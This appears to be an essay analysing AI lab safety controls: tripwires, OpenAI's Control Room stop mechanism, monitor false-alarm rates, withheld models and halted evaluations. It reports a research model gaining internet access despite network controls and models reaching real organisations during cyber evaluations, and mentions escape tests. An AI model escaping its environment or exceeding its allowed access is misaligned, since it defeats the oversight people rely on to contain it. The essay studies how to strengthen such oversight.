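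OpenAI promised to investigate newly found jailbreaks around the clock. A better safeguard would make the approval depend on what those investigations find. If anyone confirmed a jailbreak that unlocked advanced cyber help across many requests, testers would lose access to that help until OpenAI had fixed the problem and repeated its tests. Their access could also expire after, say, 60 days, so that OpenAI would have to show what it had learned before admitting more people.

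### The 11-day halt in September

On 20 September, a research model in training at OpenAI gained limited internet access despite the network controls. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reported. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the company credits its monitor with detecting the incident. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. The pause was OpenAI's second of this kind in three months.

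The incident showed that an important premise behind the August restart was unreliable. OpenAI had strengthened its network controls that month and designed them so that a single failure would not give a model unauthorised access. The large run had restarted only 23 days before the incident, although OpenAI has not identified it as the run involved. A wide halt was justified because, when a safeguard shared by many jobs fails in one of them, every approval that relied on it loses some of its support.

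On 28 September, during the halt, OpenAI published its guidelines on safety documentation for training. They apply before "continuing" a run, which implies that a run already under way needs approval again. Because these were early guidelines, their publication does not show that the run that resumed three days later had a complete safety case.

A simple tripwire is better in this case, and OpenAI has since adopted it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. This is easier to enforce than a rule about suspicious behaviour, because the model should have no connection at all, so any connection is a violation.

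OpenAI could also use its own escape tests as a tripwire. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of the training environment. If one succeeds, the company could suspend every run that depends on the same barrier, without waiting for a model in training to find the weakness too.

### GPT‑6.1 Astra stays inside

The last of these decisions was to withhold a model. In its 18 November post, OpenAI gave GPT‑6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back because more time was needed to meet the company's safety standards. That explanation leaves open which standard the model missed and what evidence would change the decision. OpenAI has a good reason to keep some details of a weakness private, but it could state the kind of result it is waiting for.

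OpenAI cannot release GPT‑6.1 Astra to the public without another safety review, but that does not settle how staff may use it. A useful tripwire would therefore suspend staff access if the model repeated whatever failure led OpenAI to withhold it. A duty to reassess should also cover closely related models. *Safety*, OpenAI's index of its posts, lists a system card for another model of the same generation, GPT‑6.1 Terra. OpenAI issued that card on 26 October as an addendum to the GPT‑6 Astra card. Reusing evidence in this way saves work, but if Terra shares training methods with GPT‑6.1 Astra, someone has to check whether it shares the fault.

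### How long a stop takes

On 9 November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, and its code requests an identification number from Control Room.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
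3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. If a person or a monitor has ended the job, the engine refuses, and the model produces nothing more for it.

OpenAI says the last output comes at most 35 seconds after the instruction. The delay arises because the inference engines briefly keep recent permissions in memory instead of checking again for every request. The company is trying to reduce the delay to zero. It put the control in the engines because researchers constantly change their own code, and a safety feature there could easily disappear.

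CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only after someone or something has decided to intervene. Under the August rule, an alert could take 30 minutes and the decision another 30, so the stop would account for only about 1 per cent of the total. Most of the possible improvement is in detecting problems and deciding how to respond. A monitor can now order a stop itself, and when it does, there is no 30-minute wait for a decision.

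CIOL also notes that OpenAI has not published any independent test of the system, how often it has stopped jobs, or how many of those stops were false alarms. The 35-second figure therefore remains a company claim, though an embedded assessor could check it in an afternoon by ordering stops at random times.

Two features of Control Room could make approvals easier to withdraw. First, the engines refuse all requests if the service fails. The Insider reports that this already applied to frontier research and that OpenAI was about to extend it to the rest. Second, every research job in which a model works as an agent must have an approved safety case. If OpenAI gave each safety case an expiry date, Control Room could automatically refuse output to a job whose approval had lapsed.

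### Anthropic's halted evaluations

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which advanced models accessed real organisations during evaluations. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and later resumed some of them.

OpenAI's pauses mostly covered particular models or jobs, whereas Anthropic suspended a kind of test. Suspending the tests is better if the fault lies in how people set them up, because the same set-up could let any capable model reach outsiders. But cyber evaluations also supply evidence for decisions about other models, and suspending them, unlike pausing training, leaves that evidence to get older. A developer that halts its tests should therefore shorten the term of any approval that relies on them, or delay new releases until it can test again.

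If a developer resumes only some tests after a halt, resuming each kind of test should count as a new decision. The developer would state what it had changed since the halt and which observation would stop the tests again. Otherwise all the tests could resume, one at a time, without anybody approving the full resumption.

### The price of false alarms

The main objection to tripwires is that they stop a lot of harmless work. OpenAI reported that its stronger security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also warned customers that Astra's monitors might interrupt legitimate tasks, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to security. eWeek expects the extra computing costs to reduce profit margins and make it harder for new companies to build frontier models.

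When danger is rare, even a good monitor raises more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 research jobs a week, of which 10 are dangerous, and its monitor flags 90 per cent of the dangerous jobs and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. That produces 9 real alarms and about 100 false ones each week, so staff who respond will find nothing wrong about eleven times out of twelve. After a month, they may start to dismiss alarms without investigating them properly.

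A second, more careful check can remove most of the false alarms. In the table, it dismisses 95 per cent of them but also wrongly dismisses a tenth of the real ones:

| | Real alarms per week | False alarms per week | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Two checks | 8 | 5 | 62% |

OpenAI's system works on this principle, running lightweight detectors before more resource-intensive investigators, and the 20 per cent overhead covers both. In the example, this approach misses about one more dangerous job each week. A developer could reduce that loss by pausing the job while the second check runs, if the check takes minutes rather than days.

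Whether to pause at every alarm depends on how harmful an incident would be compared with a pause. If a pause prevents all the harm from an incident, then with one check it is worthwhile whenever the incident would be more than about 12 times as harmful as the pause. With two checks, the figure falls to about 1.6. Delaying one experiment by an hour does little harm compared with a break-in at another company, so frequent false alarms are tolerable in that case. An 11-day halt of all frontier training is much more disruptive, so it should require a confirmed failure of a shared safeguard rather than a single alert.

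Complaints push developers to make a monitor less sensitive, because everybody notices an unnecessary interruption but may not notice a missed danger. OpenAI says it made the first version of the monitor for its long-running model deliberately conservative and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less, without weakening it. A developer should treat each adjustment as a change to a safeguard and test the new settings on past incidents and planted failures before using them. As with other small updates, it should also occasionally review the total effect of these adjustments.

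### Staff who would rather not know

Another objection is that tripwires discourage people from looking for problems. If a failed test stops a run for 11 days, the team responsible for the test has a reason to postpone it, choose an easier one, or call the result a minor anomaly. An engineer who reports a problem may also become unpopular for delaying everyone's work. A strict tripwire could therefore leave a company knowing less than it would without one.

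An approval should also end when evidence is missing. It might end if a scheduled test is more than two days late, if the monitor misses an hour of activity, or if the monitor can no longer follow the model's reasoning. A missed check then stops the run, just as finding a problem would. Control Room already applies this principle to itself by refusing output when it cannot check permissions.

A short first suspension also helps, because a team is more likely to report a doubtful result if doing so halts its work for an afternoon rather than two weeks. The longer halt can follow if the investigation confirms the problem. People outside the team should run the tests and classify the results, because reporting bad news does not delay a launch of their own. They could also plant an occasional failure in the logs, as in the drills for a release panel, to check whether anyone still reads them.
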